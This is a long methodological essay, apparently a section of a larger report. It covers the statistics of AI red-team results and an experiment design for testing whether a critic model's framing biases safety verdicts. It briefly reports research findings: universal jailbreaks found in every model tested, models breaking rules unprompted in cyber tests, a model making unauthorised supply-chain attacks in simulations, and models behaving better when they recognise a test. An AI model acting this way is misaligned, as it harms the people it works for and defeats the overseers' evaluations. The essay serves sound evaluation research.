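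*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual rule for turning a probability into a decision, which is to release the system if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 ÷ *L*, where *L* is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If the bank sets *L* at 3, the manager should release the assistant if the probability that it is unsafe is at most 25%, so she should release it at 20% but hold it at 27%. A weak alarm can therefore properly reverse a decision that was already close, and we can't tell from the reversal alone that the critic distorted anything.

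### Attacks that succeed on everything

Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that its mathematics is elementary. Its most useful point for evaluators is that the strength of the evidence from a red-team result depends on how well the attack separates unsafe systems from safe ones, not on how often it succeeds.

The next table applies this to a manager who starts at 20%. Each of the four rows describes a whole attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems. The first, third and fourth rows use Kaur's illustrative rates, which don't come from real attacks. The second row has the same rates as the critic above.

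| Succeeds on unsafe systems | Succeeds on safe systems | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 85% | 21% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

A success in the first row multiplies the odds by 9, while a success in the third multiplies them by only 1.06, which is hardly worth reporting. One failed campaign of the first kind divides the odds by 9, more than five independent failures of the third kind, which together divide them by 7.6. Kaur calculates that an evaluator using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 of them to match that one failed campaign, if the unsafe system failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on one in 2,000.

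The case in the bottom row occurs in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. A successful attack therefore could not distinguish a well-protected system from a poorly protected one, but the effort required could. For certain kinds of request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

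How often models fail a test can also distinguish them when they all fail at least once, though sometimes the rates differ only a little. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests broke the rules at least once without being prompted to. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

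An evaluator needs to know how often the attack succeeds on a model with the fault and how often it succeeds on an acceptably safe one, but most reports give neither rate. For the first, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attack on a model known to have the fault. Laboratories often build such models but seldom publish the result. The second rate is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that the comparison system is acceptably safe. If the target can recognise a test and behave better during it, the attack will separate safe from unsafe systems less well than it did on the control.

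### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur also works out what an evaluator should conclude from a fixed set of prompts, the kind of test in which nobody adapts the attacks. Suppose an unsafe system gives a harmful reply to a share *p* of such prompts and a safe one to half that share. If the replies are independent, a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* prompts without a single failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the unsafe system's chance of one divided by the safe system's:

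likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and a *p* of 0.1%, the unsafe system would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the safe one 77%, a ratio of 0.77. A clean result would then lower the manager's probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to 16%. The result is weak evidence because both systems would probably have passed.

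For exactly one failure in *n* prompts, the formula becomes

likelihood ratio of one failure = 2 × [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^(*n* − 1)

The 2 is there because the unsafe system is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. The bracket counts the other *n* − 1 prompts, on which the system behaved well. At 0.1%, the ratio is 1.54, and the manager should go from 20% to 28%. Here is the same calculation at other rates:

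| Unsafe system's failure rate | Ratio, clean result | Belief | Ratio, one failure | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 2% | 0.15 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 6% | 0.54 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 16% | 1.54 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 20% | 1.95 | 33% |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe system fails on about 0.133% of prompts, or one in 750. At that failure rate, one result raises the odds by the same factor as the other lowers them. The clean result is stronger evidence at higher rates, and the single failure is stronger at lower ones. The rate at which they are equal depends on the size of the test, and with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

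The top row correctly shows that one failure makes the system look safer. At a 1% failure rate, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts from the unsafe system and between two and three from the safe one. One failure is fewer than either, and it fits the safe system better. Kaur is correct that a clean result at this rate carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm, but this is easy to misread because both results are evidence that the system is safe.

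It is also surprising that one failure never more than doubles the odds that a system is the less safe of the two Kaur considers. This is because Kaur compares a system with one that fails half as often, a reduction that safety reports commonly claim, and both systems sometimes fail. If "safe" meant that a system never fails, one genuine failure would prove it unsafe.

All of this assumes independent trials, and in practice they often aren't. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, with small changes to one template, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the rest. Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics:

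effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation between replies within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the clean result at 0.1% becomes weaker evidence, with its ratio rising from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur calls the correction a rough guide. An adaptive attacker like PAIR violates the assumption completely, because it writes each prompt in response to the last refusal. A campaign of 90 queries should therefore be entered as one trial, and an evaluator who enters it as 90 will greatly overstate the evidence.

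Published reports don't always give readers enough information to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The number could have been anywhere from 4 to 20.

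### Can it fail, or does it fail often?

If testers can reproduce a failure, the transcript may nearly prove that the system *can* do something, such as read out a stranger's account balance. It may still provide very little evidence that the system does so often.

For the first claim, Kaur gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ *ε*, where *ε* is the probability that the testing procedure would report the failure if the system were incapable of it. Suppose the bank's reviewers would confirm a leak 1% of the time even if the assistant could not leak a balance. The ratio is then 100, and someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the assistant could leak a balance should raise that to 96% after a confirmed leak. The formula assumes that the test would always expose the ability if the assistant had it. If the test would expose it only half the time, the ratio is 50. For the second claim, as the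 table showed, one failure in 520 prompts has a ratio below 2. Kaur warns against comparing the two figures as if they measured the same thing, because a failure would then look many times more informative than a clean result.

In AISI's recent tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). One success is enough to establish that a model can do this. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for an ability, because further testing can reveal more ability but can't undo a success.

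The same reasoning doesn't apply to failure rates, because a rate found by searching for failures isn't a lower bound on the rate in ordinary use and will often be well above it. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

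A claim about how often a model misbehaves needs to state the conditions of the test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in simulated scenarios. This finding compares the models' behaviour in those scenarios and does not estimate how often Astra would attempt such attacks in a customer's deployment.

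Defenders of red-teaming can fairly reply to much of this section that red teams are meant to find worst cases, not failure rates. Bengio and colleagues say a key advantage of red teams over fixed benchmarks is that they can adapt their tests to the system and design inputs that bring out its worst behaviour. For some harms, a worst case is all an evaluator needs. If a model can give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, it hardly matters that it refused the previous 5,000 requests. Real attackers also search for failures. A thief who wants a stranger's account balance will keep trying after one refusal, so a failure that took the red team an hour to find is a fair guide to what the thief could find in an hour.

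The reply defends what red teams do well enough, but eight terrible transcripts still can't show whether the assistant has broken the bank's 6% rule. They also can't support "fundamentally unsafe" if every assistant on the market would produce eight like them after 1,000 attacks. When the aim is to find the worst case, it is useful to report how much effort that took, since effort is what separated the models in AISI's tests.

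A well-founded claim that a system can do harm may not show that it adds to the harm people could do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. For instance, an assistant that repeats the website's explanation of the fraud checks gives a thief no new information.

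### When the red team finds nothing

False reassurance is the same error in the other direction: the manager moves further towards "safe" than a clean test allows.

How far a red-team result with no failures should change an evaluator's safety conclusion depends on the failure rate she wants to rule out. If 520 independent attempts produce no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate on attempts of that kind is below about 0.57%, or one in 174. That is more than enough for a bank with a 6% limit. But a system that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass the same test about 95% of the time, and would then fail about ten times if it received 100,000 similar requests. Kaur suggests that laboratories publish the upper limit on the failure rate instead of only saying that they saw no harmful outputs, which would take no extra effort.

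For rare and catastrophic harms, the number of test prompts needed soon becomes impractical. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. If unsafe systems fail on 1% of prompts and safe ones half as often, 915 prompts without a failure would justify release. If unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of prompts, it would take 9,204, and at 0.01% it would take 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

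The upper limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is expected, since most real messages aren't attacks. It matters more how well the benchmarks match real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

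Protection can also differ greatly between kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) explains that companies have focused on protecting against a subset of dangerous requests. A new model may look very robust in the developer's own report, but within days people are posting its toxic replies to requests outside that subset. According to the talk's summary, it took five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

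A clean red-team result can depend heavily on who did the attacking, and GPT-5.6 is an example. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI's press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

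According to OpenAI's system card, as described by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to reveal similar ones.

The two results are compatible because FAR.AI used known techniques on the finished product, while AISI's testers developed attacks for this model before the fixes. FAR.AI's method found hundreds of jailbreaks in the other two models, so its clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol supports the conclusion that this model resists publicly known attacks much better than Grok 4.5 does. The result is much weaker evidence that the model would resist a skilled team with a few days to work on it, and FAR.AI warns that passing its standard does not make a model secure.

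Testers can learn more from a test in which every attack fails if they record how close each one came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by estimating the probability that each query will draw out the harmful behaviour on any one attempt, since an attack that failed once may still have one chance in 5,000 of working. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test, fit a line to how these extremes grow with the number of queries, and extend the line to the number expected after release.

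The forecasting method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by measuring the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Across all tests of the single most dangerous query, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

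A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but the bank would still learn more from the forecast than from "no leaks found". The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to refusals. The bank can't rely on either assumption if it tests with its own engineers' prompts and then releases the assistant where thieves can use it.

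## How to measure whether a critic distorts safety verdicts

Bayes' rule gives how much a finding should change an evaluator's judgement. An experiment could settle whether a critic's report moves human evaluators or judge models further than that. Comparing a neutral report with an accusing one would show whether wording changes verdicts, but measuring whether the verdicts get better or worse requires test cases with known answers.

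### Four versions of each case

Suppose the engineers prepare 200 cases. Each is a folder of 20 transcripts from one version of the assistant, which the evaluator has to call safe or unsafe. In 100 cases the engineers have planted a fault, such as reading out balances to anyone who claims to be a relative, and at least one transcript shows it. In the other 100, reviewers have read every transcript and tested the assistant at length without finding a fault. A critic model then reads all 200 folders and lists the faults it finds. The engineers leave its mistakes in, including any faults it wrongly reports in the clean folders, because a corrected list would make the critic look more reliable than it is.

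Each evaluator sees a case in one of four versions, chosen at random:

| Version | What the evaluator reads |
|---|---|
| Plain | The transcripts alone |
| Filler | The transcripts, and a text as long as the findings that contains no findings |
| Neutral | The transcripts, and the critic's findings in neutral words |
| Adversarial | The transcripts, and the same findings in adversarial words |

The filler might describe which software the engineers used and when they ran the tests. A neutral finding might read: "In transcript 12, the assistant gives the balance after the customer says he is the account holder's son." The adversarial version could call this a catastrophic failure, but it couldn't call the customer a liar, because that would be a new factual claim. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should check that both versions make the same factual claims.

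Any difference between the plain and filler versions comes from length, since a thick file may tire evaluators or suggest that there must be something to worry about. Any difference between the filler and neutral versions comes from the critic's information, and any difference between the neutral and adversarial versions comes only from the framing. Comparing the plain version with the adversarial one would combine all three effects, although it would show the bank the overall effect of giving a manager the critic's usual report.

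If critics improve judgement, evaluators should distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones better when they read neutrally worded findings than when they read filler. If adversarial framing distorts judgement, evaluators should call more cases unsafe with the adversarial wording than with the neutral wording, without distinguishing them any better. An experiment could find both effects.

The design tests only the effect of the critic's wording. A critic can also influence how a system looks by choosing which exchanges to show. Testing that would require two more versions, one with the eight worst exchanges the critic found and one with eight drawn at random from its findings.

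### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

A critic that leads evaluators to flag more unsafe cases often leads them to flag more safe ones too. Signal detection theory separates the two possible reasons for this. The primer in *Beyond detection rate* explains that the theory treats each case as giving the evaluator some amount of evidence of a fault. Unsafe cases give more evidence on average, but some safe cases give more than some unsafe ones. The evaluator says "unsafe" whenever the evidence passes her threshold.

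Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of unsafe cases that she calls unsafe, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that she calls unsafe. Then

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average unsafe case and the average safe one, as they appear to the evaluator. The criterion is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive criterion means that she is reluctant to say "unsafe", and a negative one that she says it readily. (*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models decide to act.)

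Here are invented results for 100 unsafe and 100 safe cases:

| | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| With the critic | 85 | 40 | 1.29 | −0.39 |

In the first row, *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference is 1.37, and the negative of half their sum is 0.16.

The critic made evaluators readier to say "unsafe" but no better at telling unsafe cases from safe ones. A bank that checked only the unsafe cases would miss this, because it would see only that its evaluators caught 15 more of them. Without the critic, evaluators who lowered their threshold until they caught 85 unsafe cases would have flagged about 37 safe ones. With the critic, they flagged 40, so the bank could have done as well by asking its evaluators to be stricter.

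The fall of 0.08 in sensitivity (*d′*) could be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error is about ±0.54 with one independent verdict on each case. The shift of 0.55 in the criterion is clear because it is well outside its margin of ±0.27.

The formulas also assume that evidence varies as much among unsafe cases as among safe ones, which may not hold. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, airport screeners who followed an instruction to flag bags more readily had a lower *d′*, but a related measure that allows unequal variation showed no significant change. With the same setting, that measure rises from 1.25 to 1.44 on the bank's figures, which would suggest that the critic helped. To find out which assumption fits, the bank should ask for a rating from 0 to 100 alongside each verdict. Researchers can then calculate hits and false alarms at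 several thresholds and see how one changes with the other.

Another problem is that *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flagged cases and 1 to the total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

### What extra caution costs

Evaluators made 30 misses and 20 false alarms without the critic, and 15 misses and 40 false alarms with it. Whether the bank should welcome the lower threshold depends on how harmful each type of error is.

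| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost 1 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 15 + 40 = 55 |
| A miss costs 5, a false alarm 1 | 150 + 20 = 170 | 75 + 40 = 115 |

A shift towards caution is not a fault by itself, because its effect depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. With the critic, evaluators make 15 fewer misses and 20 more false alarms. This is slightly worse overall if the two errors are equally harmful, and much better if a miss is five times as harmful. The critic breaks even when a miss is a third more harmful than a false alarm.

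*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, a 2019 study of people using automated classifiers, likewise treats the best threshold as the one that brings the highest expected payoff. In the simple version of the theory,

best *c* = ln[(safe cases ÷ unsafe cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ *d′*

If safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is 0. The evaluators were already close to that at 0.16, and the critic's report moved them past it. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is about −1.18, so the evaluators were still too lenient after reading the report.

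But an experiment with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases can give the wrong answer for ordinary use. If only 5% of the cases that managers see are unsafe, the same change would prevent 7.5 misses and cause 190 extra false alarms in 1,000 cases. A miss would have to cost over 25 times as much as a false alarm for the bank to benefit. The bank should settle on the costs and the likely share of unsafe cases before it runs the experiment, so that nobody is tempted to pick figures that favour the critic.

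### What automated alarms do to people

Psychologists have measured both quantities in people who work with automated alarms, but not in people judging AI safety. The closest study on wording comes from breast-cancer screening. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 people without medical training look for cancers in 300 mammograms each. The researchers had planted a cancer in 30 of the images. A computer aid issued alerts for 20 of those 30 and false alerts for 90 of the other 270. The alert read "Cancer Present" for some participants and "Cancer Likely" for others.

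People raised more false alarms when an alert appeared and missed more cancers when none did. Their criterion for reporting cancer was much lower on images with an alert. Misses and the criterion differed more between images with and without an alert when the alert said "present". Confident wording seems to have made people rely on the alert too much.

But Patterson and Kunar also found higher sensitivity with "present" than with "likely". People made the fewest misses overall when the aid labelled some images "Cancer Present" and showed no message on the others, and they made no more false alarms than people with the other versions. So firmer wording can influence people more and still do more good than harm. The comparison is across four separate experiments, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

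The lower criterion after an alert isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The odds of cancer were four times as high on images with an alert (20 to 90) as on the rest (10 to 180), so a rational reader would also have lowered the threshold. The bank should therefore calculate the criterion over all the cases in each version, including those where the critic raised no objection. If it looked only at folders with a serious accusation, it would mistake sensible use of the critic for bias.

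Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, randomly assigned 290 participants to judge, with or without AI help, whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation lowered their criterion by 0.19, and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Participants who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but got no recommendation, had about the same criterion as the unaided group.

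That last result suggests a simple change to the critic's report, which could point managers to transcripts and leave out any overall verdict. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task were better at it but set similar thresholds. Their participants were members of the public who varied in their knowledge of word puzzles, so this conclusion may not hold for professional safety reviewers.

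Telling people that the aid is fallible can help. Patterson and Kunar report that in an earlier study, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people relied on the aid less and tended to search more thoroughly when the researchers described it as less accurate. Such warnings may do less to reduce false alarms. In that study's first experiment, wrong cues increased false alarms whether the researchers had stressed the aid's benefits or its drawbacks, though with only about 40 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect of framing.

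The design also has to vary the quality of the critic. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used one alarm with a *d′* of 2.6 and another with a *d′* of 1.05, both with a neutral criterion. The bank could similarly give some evaluators a strong critic and others a weak one. Otherwise it would learn only how its managers respond to one critic, and the next model might be much better or worse.

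### When the evaluator is a judge model

The nearest published experiment on judge models uses restaurant recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review an assistant's answers to 19 requests, such as one for a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good service. The assistant recommended either the right restaurant or one that broke exactly one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the models could always see a customer review that exposed the error. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its choice, from no account to a detailed one that claimed to have verified the requirement in question.

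One might expect a confident account to lull the judges. Instead, it made them more suspicious:

| Assistant's account | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, claims to have verified | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

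Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop to a shift in the criterion, because overall sensitivity did not fall. By their figures, in 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, a detailed account would prevent 7 misses and cause 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The pooled figures don't show how much the judges differed. Two Claude models changed little. Qwen3-Next went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%, and its stated confidence was almost the same when it rejected a good one (94.4) as when it accepted one (94.9). Its sensitivity, calculated from its published false-alarm rates and criterion, fell from about 2.2 to 0.6, so more than its threshold changed. Gemma's sensitivity rose from about 1.9 to 2.2.

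These estimates are unreliable because the task was too easy. When a judge rejects every bad recommendation, the log-linear correction largely determines its *d′*, and a critic can't raise its hit rate. The rise in hits in the pooled results is only about four verdicts out of 285. The bank should therefore contain planted faults that evaluators sometimes miss without a critic's help.

The restaurant experiment also shows why evaluators must be able to trace a claim to its source. In half the trials, the reviews did not include the restaurant's name. About 60% of the reasons judges gave for rejecting good recommendations in those trials were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the name cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds. In the bank's experiment, every finding should include its transcript number in both the neutral and adversarial versions.

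Unlike a person, a judge model can judge the same case again with no memory of the first time, which makes harmful and helpful flips easy to count. Totals alone don't show how many verdicts changed. In the 200-case example, correct verdicts fell from 150 to 145, which could mean 15 helpful flips and 20 harmful ones, or 40 helpful and 45 harmful.

Some verdicts would flip even without the critic, so the bank should take the majority verdict of several runs, as Brown and colleagues did. It should also run two separate sets without the critic's report and compare them. If 4% of correct verdicts turn wrong between those two sets and 11% turn wrong when the report is added, only about 7 percentage points are plausibly due to the critic.

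Repeated runs don't replace a larger set of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its decision between runs on about 1% of the restaurant questions, so its second and third runs gave nearly the same decisions as the first. MiniMax M2.5 changed its decision on 17%.

The settings must stay the same throughout. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models over 168,000 trials and found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, affected both sensitivity and criterion. If the bank ran the plain version at one temperature and the adversarial version at another, it could mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of the wording.

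*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell AI-written text from human writing, includes a useful check on these measures. The researchers told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, which should shift the criterion but not sensitivity. The bank could likewise tell its judge model that 20%, 50% or 80% of cases are unsafe. If *d′* changed a good deal, the bank would have reason to doubt that it was measuring sensitivity.

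### When the evaluators are people

People remember cases they have already judged, so each person should see only one version of a case. Different people should judge each of its four versions. Every version is then tested on the same cases, so a case that looks alarming to everyone doesn't affect the results for only one version.

To count how often people change their verdicts, the bank has to record a verdict after they read the transcripts and again after they read the added text. Evaluators with the plain version should also judge the transcripts twice, since some will change their minds without new material. Reading unaided first may also be good practice. Patterson and Kunar write that radiologists normally examine a mammogram before switching on the computer aid, and that this order gave the best cancer detection in laboratory studies. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection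 to find low prevalence cancers*, people raised fewer false alarms with an interactive aid than with one that appeared automatically.

Recording a first verdict may change what evaluators do next, because they may want to defend it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were more stubborn than gullible, so an experiment that always asks for a verdict first might find little distortion. The bank could ask half its evaluators for a first verdict and compare them with the rest.

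Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure that avoids the problem. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. If a bank found that the critic badly swayed its managers, it could try this procedure with a judge model that is allowed to answer "safe".

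A lurid report on one case may leave an evaluator suspicious of the next, even if the next comes with filler. That would raise false alarms in every version and make the effect of the wording look smaller than it is. Shuffling the cases spreads the problem evenly but doesn't remove it, so it is cleaner to give each evaluator only neutral or only adversarial findings for the whole session. Thresholds can also shift over time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received recommendations lowered theirs further between the training phase and the test.

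The analysis has to allow for differences between evaluators and between cases. A suitable model is

*z*(probability of saying "unsafe") = −*c* + *d′* × *x* + evaluator + case

Here *x* is ½ for an unsafe case and −½ for a safe one, and each of the four versions has its own *c* and *d′*. The evaluator term represents how readily a person says "unsafe", and the case term represents how alarming a folder looks to everyone. If researchers leave out the case term, they will treat 40 verdicts on one strange folder as 40 independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, they are worth only about 4.5 independent verdicts by the rule for families of similar prompts. The model should also let the effect of the wording vary between folders and between people, because a few folders or people could account for the whole average effect. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one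 of their 19 items at a time, and their main result barely changed.

How many verdicts would be enough? Suppose the neutral findings lead evaluators to flag 20% of safe cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise with the adversarial wording, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need roughly these numbers of independent verdicts on safe cases in each of the two versions:

| Rise in false alarms | Verdicts on safe cases, per version |
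|---|---|
| From 20% to 40% | 80 |
| From 20% to 30% | 290 |
| From 20% to 25% | 1,100 |

If 80 managers each judged 40 cases, with ten in each version and half of the cases safe, the bank would have 400 verdicts on safe cases per version. That would be enough to detect a rise of ten points, as long as overlap between the verdicts didn't reduce their effective number by more than about a quarter.

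Changes in sensitivity are harder to detect than changes in the criterion. At hit and false-alarm rates like those in the 200-case example, detecting a shift of 0.3 in the criterion takes about 170 cases of each kind per version, while detecting an equal shift in *d′* takes about 670. An experiment large enough to detect distortion may therefore be far too small to detect the benefit of the critic's information. If the bank finds a clear effect of framing and no significant gain from information, that doesn't show the critic is useless.

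### The release decision

A manager's job is to decide whether customers get the assistant, so the experiment should record that decision as well as her rating of the danger. The two can change separately. Her rating might rise from 30 to 45 out of 100 without changing her decision, while a rise from 48 to 52 might lead her to stop a launch.

Managers' release decisions can be scored against the bank's 6% limit. Engineers could build some versions of the assistant that fail on about 3% of attacks and others that fail on about 9%, and confirm these rates with a large number of carefully scored attacks. They could then give managers the test results along with one of the four kinds of added text. The correct decision is to release the 3% versions and hold the 9% versions. A manager who has seen the test results but holds a 3% version after reading "fundamentally unsafe" has made the error that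 the critics of adversarial framing fear.

The experiment will yield far fewer release decisions than folder verdicts, because each decision requires a whole assistant and a lot of reading. If 80 managers make four decisions each, one in each version, there are 80 decisions per version, and only 40 of those concern an assistant that deserves release. The experiment could then reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of these assistants wrongly held back. For smaller changes, the bank would have to rely on the folder verdicts and hope that managers who are easily swayed on folders are also easily swayed on releases, which the experiment can check only roughly.

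### When people can't label everything

When a fault is planted in a reply, the correct verdict is already known. If the test bank also includes thousands of ordinary replies, a judge model will have to label most of them, and its errors will distort every hit rate and false-alarm rate. The judge must never see the critic's report, or its labels will contain the bias that the experiment is meant to measure. Statisticians can correct for the judge's errors using a small sample of replies that people have labelled by hand.

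Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, explains one method, prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate, on the small sample)

Suppose the judge model flags 8% of 1,000 replies. On a further 200 replies, chosen in the same way, it flags 16, and people judge 10 to be harmful. The estimated share of harmful replies is 8% + (5% − 8%) = 5%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The 200 human labels alone would also give 5%, but with a margin of about 3.0 points. Adding the judge's verdicts makes the estimate less precise because half of its flags are wrong.

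A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts according to how informative they are. For this judge, the weight is about 0.49 and the margin falls to 2.5 points, a modest improvement from 1,000 machine verdicts. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that in the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), PPI++ was more efficient than the older correction, which uses the judge's hit and false-alarm rates, especially for poor judges.

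However, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the older correction remains valid even when the large set contains a different share of good replies from the human-labelled sample, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In one of their examples, getting a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine verdicts. They also suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first to see which of the judge's two error rates contributes more uncertainty, then using more of the remaining labels to estimate that rate.

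The error rates often change. Fiedler compared two models on a set of biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A judge model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with a single human-labelled sample for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, and the margin of error excluded the true difference. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

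Experiments on critics are especially exposed to this problem, because the critic is supposed to change the evaluator's error rates. In the earlier illustration, a critic's objections led the bank's judge model to flag about 101 replies in 1,000 instead of 80. If the bank corrected the new figure with error rates measured before the judge read any objections, it would estimate that 7.8% of replies were harmful, when the true rate was still 5%. People therefore need to label a sample in each of the four versions. Using one sample for all of them would save money but could easily hide the effect the bank is looking for.

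### Cases that only seem clean

The weakest part of the design is the "safe" label, because reviewers can show that a folder contains a leak but can't show that an assistant has no faults. Some cases labelled safe will have faults that everyone missed. A good critic may find them, and the experiment would then count the critic's best findings as false alarms.

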